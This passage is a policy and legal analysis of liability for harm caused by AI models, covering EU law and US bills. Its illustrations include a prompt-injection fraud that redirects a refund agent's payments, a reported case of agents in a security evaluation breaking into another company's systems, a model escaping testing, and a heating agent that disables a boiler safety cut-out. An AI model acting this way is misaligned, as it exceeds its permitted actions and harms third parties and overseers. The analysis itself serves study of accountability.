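At least four countries had adopted their national laws by early December 2026. Hungary's parliament did so first, in December 2025, and Reed Smith reports that Lithuania and Croatia followed in June and July 2026. The German parliament voted on 8 October, and the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Nicolas (2026) describes it in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989.

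Other countries will probably be late. Austria's justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament on 4 December. In August, Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. But the Netherlands and Slovakia had bills in parliament, which the firm expected to pass in the autumn.

The delay matters to victims because a directive binds governments, not companies. Someone injured by a faulty app in a country that has not yet written the directive into its law would generally have to claim under the old national law, although judges should interpret that law in line with the directive where they can.

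The national laws won't be identical either. Finland plans to keep denying makers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Denmark's draft would add distributors to an already long chain of defendants by making them liable for carelessness unless they prove they were careful. Few software companies will write a separate version for Finland, so the strictest national law may influence the product that customers elsewhere receive.

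### A single operator instead

In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), Bertolini, an Italian professor of private law, recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single responsible operator. He wrote the study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee and wanted to keep national laws from diverging. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems* reports his conclusion that the revised directive doesn't sufficiently address the risks of such systems.

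The idea goes back at least to an earlier study with the same title, Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020), which proposed holding strictly liable whoever is best able to control and manage a risk, as a "single entry point for litigation". The proposal is close to Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider. It is less drastic than channelling because the law could still give that party recourse.

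In the mower case, Bertolini's test would probably select the mower maker, which decides when an update goes out and could recall it the next morning. The choice isn't obvious, though, because the software company knows more about how the vision model fails. The guest would gain little from having a single defendant, since she can already claim full compensation from the mower maker. She would gain more if strict liability no longer required her to show a defect.

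The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, wouldn't have concentrated liability in one party either. It was meant to help victims claiming under national negligence rules, mainly by making evidence easier to obtain and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. Stanciuc reports that the Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make European business more competitive. Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes* notes that many members of the parliament criticised the decision.

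The debate resumed in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the debate to recent incidents involving AI agents.

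Van Sparrentak's request addresses a gap in the revised product liability rules. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. A developer whose model escaped from a test and damaged strangers' computers could use that defence, unless a court decided that the developer's own use of the model counted as putting it into service. Companies whose computers were damaged couldn't claim compensation under the directive in either case.

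## Who controls the risks of a general-purpose AI model

The first premise of the case for concentrated liability is that the named company controls the main risks. The maker of a robot mower decides what the machine is for and when to update it, but the developer of a *general-purpose AI model*, one that can perform many different tasks, decides much less. One customer may use the model to summarise contracts and another to help teach children, and the developer may know little about either use.

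Suppose a furniture retailer builds a customer-service agent on a general-purpose AI model. The agent answers customers' messages about late or damaged deliveries, and it can look up orders and issue refunds. A fraudster poses as a customer whose sofa arrived broken, and the agent sends the customer's £600 refund to the fraudster's bank account. The developer trained the model, a cloud company runs it, and the retailer connected it to the payment system.

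### From training to use

The developer can train the model to distinguish the retailer's instructions from text that customers supply. This matters because a fraudster can hide an instruction to pay him inside an attached letter, which is called *prompt injection*. The retailer may be able to train the model further on its conversations with customers, but it can't redo the original training and seldom knows what data the developer used.

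The developer also controls the release. It can delay a model that is fooled by such letters too often, sell access only to companies it has checked, and tell those companies what the model does badly.

The host runs the model on its servers and can keep records, block accounts and filter messages. A host that serves 50 retailers may notice the same forged letter at several of them before any one retailer sees a pattern. But only the retailer can ask the delivery firm whether the sofa was really broken. If a cloud company is the host, the developer may not see the conversations.

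The retailer makes most of the decisions about integration, which means connecting the model to other software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes a model's output from an agent's decision and action, and divides an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. The retailer could let its agent propose refunds but not pay them. The retailer could also set the payment system to send refunds only to the card used for the purchase, a rule the developer can recommend but can't install. This rule would stop the fraudster however convincing his letter was.

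Some risks come from how systems are connected. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update that makes the ratings more accurate could make the alarms less reliable, even though the alarm system hasn't changed. A new version of the model could disrupt the refund agent in the same way. Only the retailer can repeat its tests on the whole agent, but it needs the developer or host to give it notice of the change and time to test.

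Customers can keep their passwords secret, describe the damage honestly and report a refund that never arrives, but they can't inspect the model or the payment system. The fraudster is also a user, and liability will deter him only if somebody can find him.

### Which company should act

Suppose 50 retailers use the model, and each one's customers lose £40,000 a year to misdirected refunds. The developer could spend £200,000 on training that would prevent a quarter of the losses. Each retailer could spend £5,000 on the card rule, which would prevent three quarters of its customers' losses.

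| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Developer's training | £200,000 | £1,500,000 | £1,700,000 |
| Retailers' card rule | £250,000 | £500,000 | £750,000 |
| Both | £450,000 | £375,000 | £825,000 |

The card rule alone is best because, once it is in place, the extra training would cost £200,000 and prevent only £125,000 of losses. A law that made each retailer liable would produce this result. If the law instead made only the developer liable, the developer would have to make the card rule a condition of access and check that each retailer followed it.

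The answer changes if a customer gets the retailer's agent to write malicious software. The retailer can limit its agent to questions about furniture, but the customer can try another product built on the same model. The developer can train the model to refuse in every product, and the host can look for repeated attempts.

The retailer therefore has more control over harm that depends on the access it gave the agent, while the developer has more control over dangerous abilities that the model has wherever it runs.

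### When anyone can download the model

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, so a developer that publishes the weights gives up the precautions that depend on hosting. The developer can't read the retailer's records, block a fraudster's account or withdraw a faulty version. If it publishes a safer version, the retailer decides whether to install it.

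The retailer gains control it would not have over a hosted model. The version it tested won't change without warning, and it can train the model to handle the kinds of fraud it faces. It can also remove safeguards, deliberately or by careless training.

The second premise, that the named company keeps control throughout the system's life, therefore fails for most open-weight developers. They control only the original training, the testing and the decision to publish, so making them liable for later harm would affect only those steps. A developer that expected large claims might test for longer, or might keep the weights to itself and sell access instead. Selling access would improve monitoring, but users who had good reasons to run the model themselves could no longer do so.

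### When the developer uses its own model

If the developer used the refund agent for its own subscribers, it would control the training, the hosting and the card rule. It would also bear the whole loss and could not leave the safety work to another company. The same is true of agents that write code or run experiments internally, some of which may have access to much more than a refund budget. Considering control alone, the case for making the developer liable is strongest when it uses its own agents.

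But fewer outsiders can notice a problem when a developer uses its own model. A retailer can complain about a bad model or change supplier, whereas the developer's own managers may put up with faults in a tool that speeds up their work. Making the company liable also doesn't settle which of its employees must act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a voluntary code under which developers assign four responsibilities for the gravest risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. In effect, the code is an attempt to recreate within one company some of the checks that separate companies might provide.

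The law may also apply too late in a model's development. The EU's AI Act imposes its duties for general-purpose models once a model is on the market, and it largely exempts earlier research and testing. Schnurr says the point at which internal use counts as placing a model on the market needs clarifying. He raises a similar doubt about unreleased models that developers test on public comparison sites or show to selected business customers.

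### Who takes on the provider's duties in EU law

The AI Act sets safety duties but doesn't cover compensation. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act has one rule for companies that alter an AI system, such as the complete refund agent, and the European Commission has issued guidance on companies that alter the model inside such a system.

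The rule for systems concerns high-risk uses, which include recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the Act's wording as of July 2026, sets out three ways in which another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
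- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee it in the original safety assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose the provider assessed.

Answering questions about sofas isn't normally a high-risk use, so the retailer can connect its agent to the payment system without triggering this rule. If it later adapted the agent to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider would no longer count as the provider of the adapted system, but would still have to supply technical documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give the retailer access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that its system must not be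 turned into a high-risk one. A cautious developer has good reason to include such a statement, even though the retailer may need the developer's help most when making this kind of change.

Schnurr points out that the rule fits agents badly because it assumes that somebody chooses the purpose. The refund agent might have access to staff records so that it can pass on complaints, and then start rating employees without being asked. Evaluating employees can be a high-risk use, but it is unclear who changed the purpose. Schnurr expects the high-risk requirements to apply from late 2027 or 2028, so companies have some time to prepare.

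For models, the test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or *systemic risk*, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The Commission presumes that it does if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A retailer that used 10²⁰ calculations to train the model on its old conversations would reach a hundred-thousandth of that threshold.

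According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

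The amount of computing used to modify a model is a rough measure of danger, because a short round of training can weaken the model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original computing. The Commission could still find such a change significant, since the one-third figure is only a presumption. If it did not, the company that weakened the safeguards would not take on the model provider's duties, and the original developer might be unable to restore the safeguards.

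The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that they aren't legally binding but show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

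### A weak rule for one company

When two companies can both make a product safer, a rule for one may lead the other to do less. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this with a developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's AI model, as the retailer does. The rules they consider are minimum safety standards, not liability for damages.

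In the simplest version, the developer first brings the model to safety level β₀ at a cost of c₀β₀². The specialist then raises it to β₁ at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². The product earns revenue of rβ₁, which rises with safety, and the companies divide it in proportions they agreed beforehand. Both obey any standard that applies to them, but either can abandon the project, which leaves both with nothing.

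The table sets r and both cost factors to 1 and divides the revenue equally.

| Minimum standard | Developer's safety level | Finished product's safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a standard, the developer does some of the safety work because the specialist would not make up for all the work it skipped. Once a standard requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.4, the developer can do nothing and still receive half the revenue from a product at that level. The developer earns slightly more, the specialist earns much less, and the product is less safe than it would be without the standard.

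Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak standard for the specialist alone will backfire in this way. A weak standard is one below the safety level the companies would have reached anyway. They do not prove the same for rules aimed only at the developer, and in their example with three specialists, such a rule slightly improved safety for all three. The strong standards in the last row benefit everyone because each company can rely on the other to do its part.

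A retailer that is liable for every misdirected refund keeps saving money as it prevents more of them, whereas a minimum standard gives it no such incentive once it has met the standard. Negligence is closer to a minimum standard. If courts required very little care from retailers and none from developers, a developer might leave even that care to the retailers.

### Liability that comes back as a higher fee

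*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one model provider and several similar firms. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. The firms then do their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents become rarer as the companies add training data, but each addition helps less than the last. At first, only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The model is useful to the firms, but not enough for one to drive its rivals out of business.

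The provider has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because it captures only part of the benefit. Suppose a £100,000 safety project would raise the profits of ten retailers by £20,000 each, or £200,000 in total, before any change in fees. If the provider could recover 40% of that in fees, it would receive £80,000, which is less than the project costs, and would turn it down. The retailers would be better off paying for the project together, but each bargains separately.

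Tsoy doesn't find the backfiring effect. In Tsoy's analysis, a weak standard for the firms changes nothing, and a stricter one never reduces the provider's investment, though it may make the AI model too expensive to use. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the negotiation probably matters too. Laufer and colleagues' developer agrees on its share of the revenue before doing any safety work, whereas Tsoy's provider negotiates afterwards and can't charge as much for a less safe model.

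An extension of Tsoy's model makes the provider liable for accidents. Safety investment stays exactly the same under these conditions:

- The law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider without increasing the total.
- The provider charges according to how much text the model processes.
- The provider and each firm bargain over the fee and the firm's own safety work together.

If a retailer expects £40,000 a year in accident costs and the law moves £15,000 of that to the provider, the provider raises the retailer's fees by £15,000 and both companies' profits stay the same. Concentrating liability in the provider would then change who pays the victim, but not the engineering.

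The third condition is hard to meet because the provider must be able to agree with each retailer on precautions, such as the card rule, and rely on the retailer to take them. That may be realistic with a few large retailers, but it isn't with thousands of small ones that accept standard terms online.

The result also doesn't hold if the law adds liability for harm that neither company paid for before, such as losses to strangers. Extra liability makes safety work more valuable, but it also lowers profits, which reduces the incentive to invest. In Tsoy's model, investment rises if safety work can prevent most of the additional cost and may fall otherwise.

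Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. Tsoy's model therefore can't show that developer liability would be pointless in a disaster, where most victims would never have signed a contract with either company.

### How far a developer resembles the British entity

A developer that hosts its own model has some of the powers of an authorised self-driving entity. It can correct a fault for every customer at once, search its records for similar cases and suspend the service. EU law also gives developers of the most capable models a continuing duty, similar to the entity's duty to keep a vehicle safe after authorisation. The European Commission (2025) expects these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, which it counts from the start of the main training run.

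The main difference is that British officials authorise a complete car for stated places and conditions, whereas general-purpose systems, as Schnurr observes, usually have no initial assessment that defines their purpose. Nobody can judge whether a model is safe enough to issue refunds without knowing whether it can pay only £20 to the original card or any amount to any account. The retailer decides this, often after the developer has finished testing.

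If the developer sold a finished refund agent that could pay no more than £100, and only to the original card, the developer would be much more like the authorized entity. It would have chosen those limits, tested the product within them and kept the ability to enforce them. If the retailer designs the agent itself, the retailer is the better candidate for liability for harm caused by misdirected refunds, although it still depends on the developer to correct the model.

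For dangerous abilities such as writing malicious software, the developer is the closest equivalent to the authorized entity, regardless of what the retailer builds, but only while the developer controls access to the model. After the developer publishes the weights, a regulator could still fine it for poor testing, but could not order it to take the model out of use.

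## Proposals to make frontier AI developers liable or to shield them

American tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, already applies to AI developers, but what it requires of them is uncertain. Yale law professor Ramakrishnan finds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that only ordinary negligence liability clearly covers them, because no state court has settled whether software is a product or a service.

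The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law for much of AI regulation. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, think this would work better than new rules. On 9 October the administration's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. But lawyers told Eastland that few precedents establish who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a developer has to be.

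Some proposals from legislators and scholars would make a developer pay for a catastrophe no matter how careful it was, while others would protect a developer that was careless.

### Three lawsuits

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The judge also let her pursue claims against Google as an alleged component supplier. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and four related ones, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

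In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had taken his own life sued OpenAI in San Francisco over his conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges defective design and negligence. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues, among other things, that he used ChatGPT in ways its terms forbid. Much of the dispute over the proposals is likewise about how far a developer should be held responsible for what users do with a model.

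In both cases, the company that offered the chatbot had also built it, so neither is likely to show how a court would divide damages between a developer and a separate deployer.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into another AI company's systems. In November, the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit doesn't involve a customer, and a win for California would give developers a reason to contain their models during testing, a stage that the EU's product liability rules may not cover.

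### Strict liability for catastrophes

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published two model bills for state legislatures to adopt. The stricter one, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, applies when an AI model causes at least one of these:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
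- more than $1bn of property damage within 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

The bill also adds up deaths and injuries across all of one developer's models over 12 months, so a hundred unconnected deaths in a year would trigger it just as a single disaster would.

The developer has to pay regardless of fault. It can't argue that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, a defence California has already abolished for AI generally. The bill covers companies that have used more than about 10²⁶ calculations in a training run and control a model capable of catastrophic harm. If one such company trains a model and another extends its abilities, they are jointly and severally liable and can recover from each other according to what each contributed.

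The bill exempts deployers, cloud companies, resellers and users from liability unless the developer controls them. This is close to channelling, but the exemption covers only claims under the bill. Victims could still sue a deployer for negligence under existing law, so the deployer keeps some reason to take care.

The developer has fewer ways to secure that care by contract than the software company had in the taxi example. The institute's bill would void any clause that required a deployer to reimburse a developer for liability under it. The institute reasonably wants to stop large developers from pushing their liability onto small customers, but the ban would also void clauses that apply only to careless customers. A developer would have to rely on inspections, prices and the threat of cutting off access.

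The high threshold also distorts the developer's incentive to limit harm. If a faster response to a cyberattack held the damage to $900m instead of $1.1bn, the developer would save $1.1bn under the bill by preventing $200m of harm. If another response cut the damage from $900m to $100m, it would prevent four times as much harm but save the developer nothing under the bill. Negligence law would have to supply the incentive below the threshold.

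A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of publication, including those caused by altered copies. A company publishing weights in 2027 would need to consider what people might do with them in 2032, using tools that don't yet exist.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) expects strict liability to give developers a strong incentive to make models safe before release. The bill prescribes no tests, so developers could choose their own safety measures. A developer might search longer for dangerous abilities, check its customers' identities or watch for attackers who use the same technique from many accounts, and it would benefit from any of these measures that prevented a catastrophe.

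In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, the law professor Gabriel Weil goes further and argues for strict liability for advanced AI even when fewer than a hundred people die. He also argues for punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have become disasters too large for any company to pay for. Those damages would give developers a reason to treat near misses as seriously as accidents.

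An Institute for Law & AI commentary on California's proposed rules similarly argues that developers should ask how to make a system safe, not which boxes they must tick to stop the state's attorney general from proving a breach.

### Treating the model as a product

The second bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, also covers ordinary injuries. It treats a frontier model as a product, even if customers can use it only over the internet, and treats the developer as its manufacturer. Distributors and deployers are jointly and severally liable with the developer if the model is defective and their own conduct helped cause the harm.

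Suppose a property company builds an agent on a frontier model to run the heating in its apartment blocks. Staff must approve each change, but the agent sends 400 requests a day, so they turn approvals off. One night the agent disables a boiler's safety cut-out to save gas. Carbon monoxide injures six tenants, whose losses come to $3m.

The developer might point out that it supplied an approval feature and that the property company switched it off. Under the bill, a control that is impractical in real working conditions doesn't protect the developer by itself. The court would consider whether a person could have understood what the agent was doing and stopped it in time. It would also consider whether the developer had tested the controls in realistic conditions, hired sufficiently independent people to look for failures, and retested after major changes.

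If the model was defective, the tenants could recover all $3m from either company. If a court put 60% of the responsibility on the developer, the developer's share would be $1.8m and the property company's $1.2m. When dividing the cost, the court would have to consider how much each company knew about the model's behaviour, which will often increase the developer's share. The bill voids contracts that would pass this share back to the property company, but it doesn't control prices, so the developer could recover some of its expected liability through higher fees, as in Tsoy's model.

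A developer stops being the manufacturer if it proves that somebody else altered the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't count, and neither does a change that the developer should have known its release would enable. Developers know that some people strip the safeguards from published weights, so a developer would usually remain liable for the resulting harm. The EU's rule for modified models, by contrast, uses a computing threshold that such a change would seldom reach.

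This bill gives engineers more guidance about testing, monitoring and restriction than any of the other proposals. It lists limits on how fast a customer can use the model, monitoring after release, procedures for withdrawing a faulty version, and safeguards against hidden instructions. Developers must keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer can't produce these records, a court may assume they would have counted against it.

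The list could also encourage developers to favour precautions that are easy to document. The bill limits this incentive by making neither regulatory compliance nor matching the state of the art a complete defence. EU law is more lenient towards manufacturers, generally excusing them from liability for undiscoverable defects.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a federal product liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, in 2025. It would let people sue developers in federal court over careless design, missing warnings, broken promises about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A deployer would be liable mainly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The sponsors argue in the bill's findings, as reproduced on congress.wiki, that unpredictable allocation of liability endangers the public and small businesses.

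The heating accident shows that such predictions would still be hard to make. The property company would argue that turning off approvals was an ordinary use of the settings, and the developer would call it misuse.

### Bills about what agents do

Several proposals from autumn 2026 address harm that AI agents cause without anyone having asked for it. The best developed is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

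The heating agent fits this description well, since neither company wanted it to disable the cut-out and the tenants had no part in running it. The rule fits deliberate misuse less well, because if a criminal tells a model to attack a hospital and it does so, the user intended the attack, and a court would have to decide whose intention counts.

A developer facing this liability would have good reason to restrict an agent's access to safety equipment, bank accounts and other people's computers, and to watch for unexpected attempts to reach them. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. A regulator could block a release and limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities.

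The developer would then resemble Britain's authorised self-driving entity, but would also owe damages directly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, adds that states could set stronger protections. But most of the measures would not start for 18 months, and Maloy is the only Republican sponsor.

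Representative Lori Trahan's more limited draft, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, and would add criminal penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Its supporters argue that the bill would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

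In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill closer to a negligence standard. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Overriding state laws could be a major drawback for supporters of strict liability, because the Future of Life Institute wrote its bills for the states.

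### Improving negligence instead

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers. Product liability usually depends on someone supplying a product, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally or that someone steals from its servers. It also applies poorly to a developer that sells a dangerous but functional model to a careless customer. Negligence covers all of these cases because anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of injury must take reasonable care.

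Negligence law is broad but has gaps. Suppose an AI sales agent deceives a customer out of money. The customer could sue a human salesman for fraud, but software can't commit fraud in the legal sense. Even a careless developer may owe nothing, because negligence law seldom compensates purely financial or emotional harm.

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts close this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents whose conduct would be seriously unlawful if a person did the same. A developer would then have a reason to test a sales agent for dishonesty as well as for physical danger.

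He also wants to help victims who can't find out what went wrong inside the company. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child to harm himself, a jury could infer carelessness from the behaviour alone. A stronger rule would make the developer prove it had been careful. The injured tenants could then bring a case without first hiring experts to examine the developer's tests.

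This would bring negligence closer to strict liability, but a developer could still win by showing that it took reasonable care. Supporters of strict liability would object that a jury can't see every precaution the developer neglected.

Ramakrishnan does not think damages are enough under any liability standard, partly because the prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating risks. He calls for regulation that lets government or neutral experts check how developers investigate and reduce those risks.

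### Protection from liability

State legislators have often preferred requiring developers to publish safety information over making them liable for damages. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have exposed large developers to liability for critical harms. Its successor, SB 53, requires safety documents, with penalties for noncompliance. SB 53's sponsor, Scott Wiener, ended a message announcing the amended text with "No liability," according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

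Illinois considered a bill that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms on two conditions. According to the official summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the developer must not have caused the harms intentionally or recklessly, and it must have published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. A developer would also count as compliant if it agreed to follow the EU's safety requirements or signed a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

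PPC Land reports that SB 3444 defined critical harms as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1bn of property damage, and that OpenAI supported the bill. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill uses similar figures but would make developers pay regardless of fault, whereas SB 3444 would have excused them from paying for harm caused by carelessness.

SB 3444 would have given developers good reason to publish a plan, but less reason to carry it out well. If an engineer carelessly skipped a test in the plan and a catastrophe followed, victims would have had to show that the company was reckless. A developer that ignored repeated warnings might still have lost its protection, so the bill left some incentive to respond to known dangers.

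Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. In late March it was in a Senate committee, which had until 24 April to act on it. Anthropic supported a competing bill, SB 3261, which required incident reports and made developers liable for certain serious harms to children. In July the state enacted a third bill, SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law follows the California and New York model and also requires independent audits.

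Senator Cynthia Lummis's federal RISE Act of 2025 also offered conditional protection. VentureBeat (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine a liability shield for AI developers with a duty to publish information about models and their training. It covered AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use for their clients. A professional can check a tool's advice before acting on it, so the case for shifting responsibility to the user is stronger for these tools than for an agent that acts by itself.

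Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House on AI, proposed in 2025 that private organisations authorised and overseen by the government should certify developers that volunteer for inspection. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of models. Ball thinks private bodies could adapt their standards faster than a government regulator.

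A reader of Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, compared a related idea of his with the car industry, where outside assessors check software against detailed international standards. The comparison is encouraging, but car engineers wrote those standards after learning from decades of crashes and recalls, and AI certifiers would have much less experience to draw on. Developers might also look for the most lenient certifier. The government could withdraw that certifier's authority, but only if it noticed the leniency in time.

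The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI without regulating model development. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has a financial interest in keeping their liability low. Its position makes most sense for a fraudster whom the police can find and who has money to repay, but much less for an anonymous attacker who uses a model to do more damage than he could ever pay for.

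### Two accidents compared

The heating accident and a deliberate attack show the main differences. In the attack, criminals trick a hosted model into helping them shut down hospital computers, and 120 patients die. The criminals are liable, but nobody can find them. The table assumes that the developer qualified for any protection on offer and wasn't reckless.

| Proposal | Basis of liability or protection | Six injured tenants | 120 deaths after the attack | What it mainly rewards |
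|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's catastrophe bill | Developer liable regardless of fault | No claim under the bill | Developer pays | Testing for dangerous abilities, restricting access |
| Weil's proposal | Strict liability with punitive damages | Developer probably pays, and pays more if the failure could have been far worse | Developer pays | Reducing catastrophic risk, learning from near misses |
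| Institute's product bill | Defective model | Developer and property company | Developer, if its safeguards were inadequate | Realistic tests, usable controls, monitoring |
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design, poor warnings or a defect | Developer, and perhaps the property company if it misused the system | Developer, if the design was at fault | Safer design, clear warnings |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Unintended action by a model | Developer | Uncertain, because the criminals intended the attack | Limits on agents, monitoring of their actions |
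| Ramakrishnan's negligence | Lack of reasonable care | Either company, or both | Developer, if it was careless | Precautions that a court can assess |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protection for published plans | No protection, so ordinary law applies | Developer protected | Publishing plans, avoiding recklessness |
| Ball's certification | Protection for certified developers | Probably no protection, unless the property company misused the model | Developer protected | Whatever the certifier requires |

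The proposals differ most in how they treat the attack. The families could recover everything from the developer under the institute's catastrophe bill, but nothing from it under either of the last two proposals. Nearly all the proposals leave the tenants somebody to sue, although the property company may be easier to sue than the developer.

The attack is also where monitoring by the developer or host could matter most, because the hospital doesn't know who is using the model and the criminals won't report their own use. Shielding the developer from liability removes one financial reason to watch for them, unless a certifier or regulator requires monitoring.

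### Who should pay for misuse

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for misuse is that such a rule holds the developer liable for all the harm but ignores benefits the developer can't turn into revenue. Suppose a model that finds security holes in software saves hospitals, banks and their customers $100m a year, but they pay only $10m for it. Criminals who get past the developer's checks use the same model to cause $30m of damage.

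The model's benefits exceed its harms by $70m a year. Under strict liability, the developer would receive $10m and pay $30m, so it would keep the model off the market. Under negligence, a developer that had made reasonable checks would owe nothing and would release it. The stricter rule would therefore cost society $70m a year, even though the developer had calculated correctly.

The Institute for Law & AI's commentary accepts that the effect on innovation is the strongest objection to strict liability, but replies that the rule only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This is a good answer when developers can charge for most of the value they create. In the example, they would need to collect more than 30% of that value, but they collect 10%.

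A government could keep strict liability and pay the developer for some of the wider benefit. If it gave the developer $25m a year to supply the model to hospitals, the developer would make $5m after paying for the damage from misuse, and would still save a dollar for every dollar of damage it prevented. But officials would have to estimate the benefit and find the money before anyone saw the results.

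Negligence can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the same model saved its users only $20m a year and still caused $30m of damage. A developer with good checks might release it because the developer would keep its $10m in fees and pay nothing for the harm. A court could prevent this by treating the release itself as careless. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is flexible enough to consider wider benefits, but a jury would need fairly good estimates of the benefits and harms to tell the $100m model from the $20m one.

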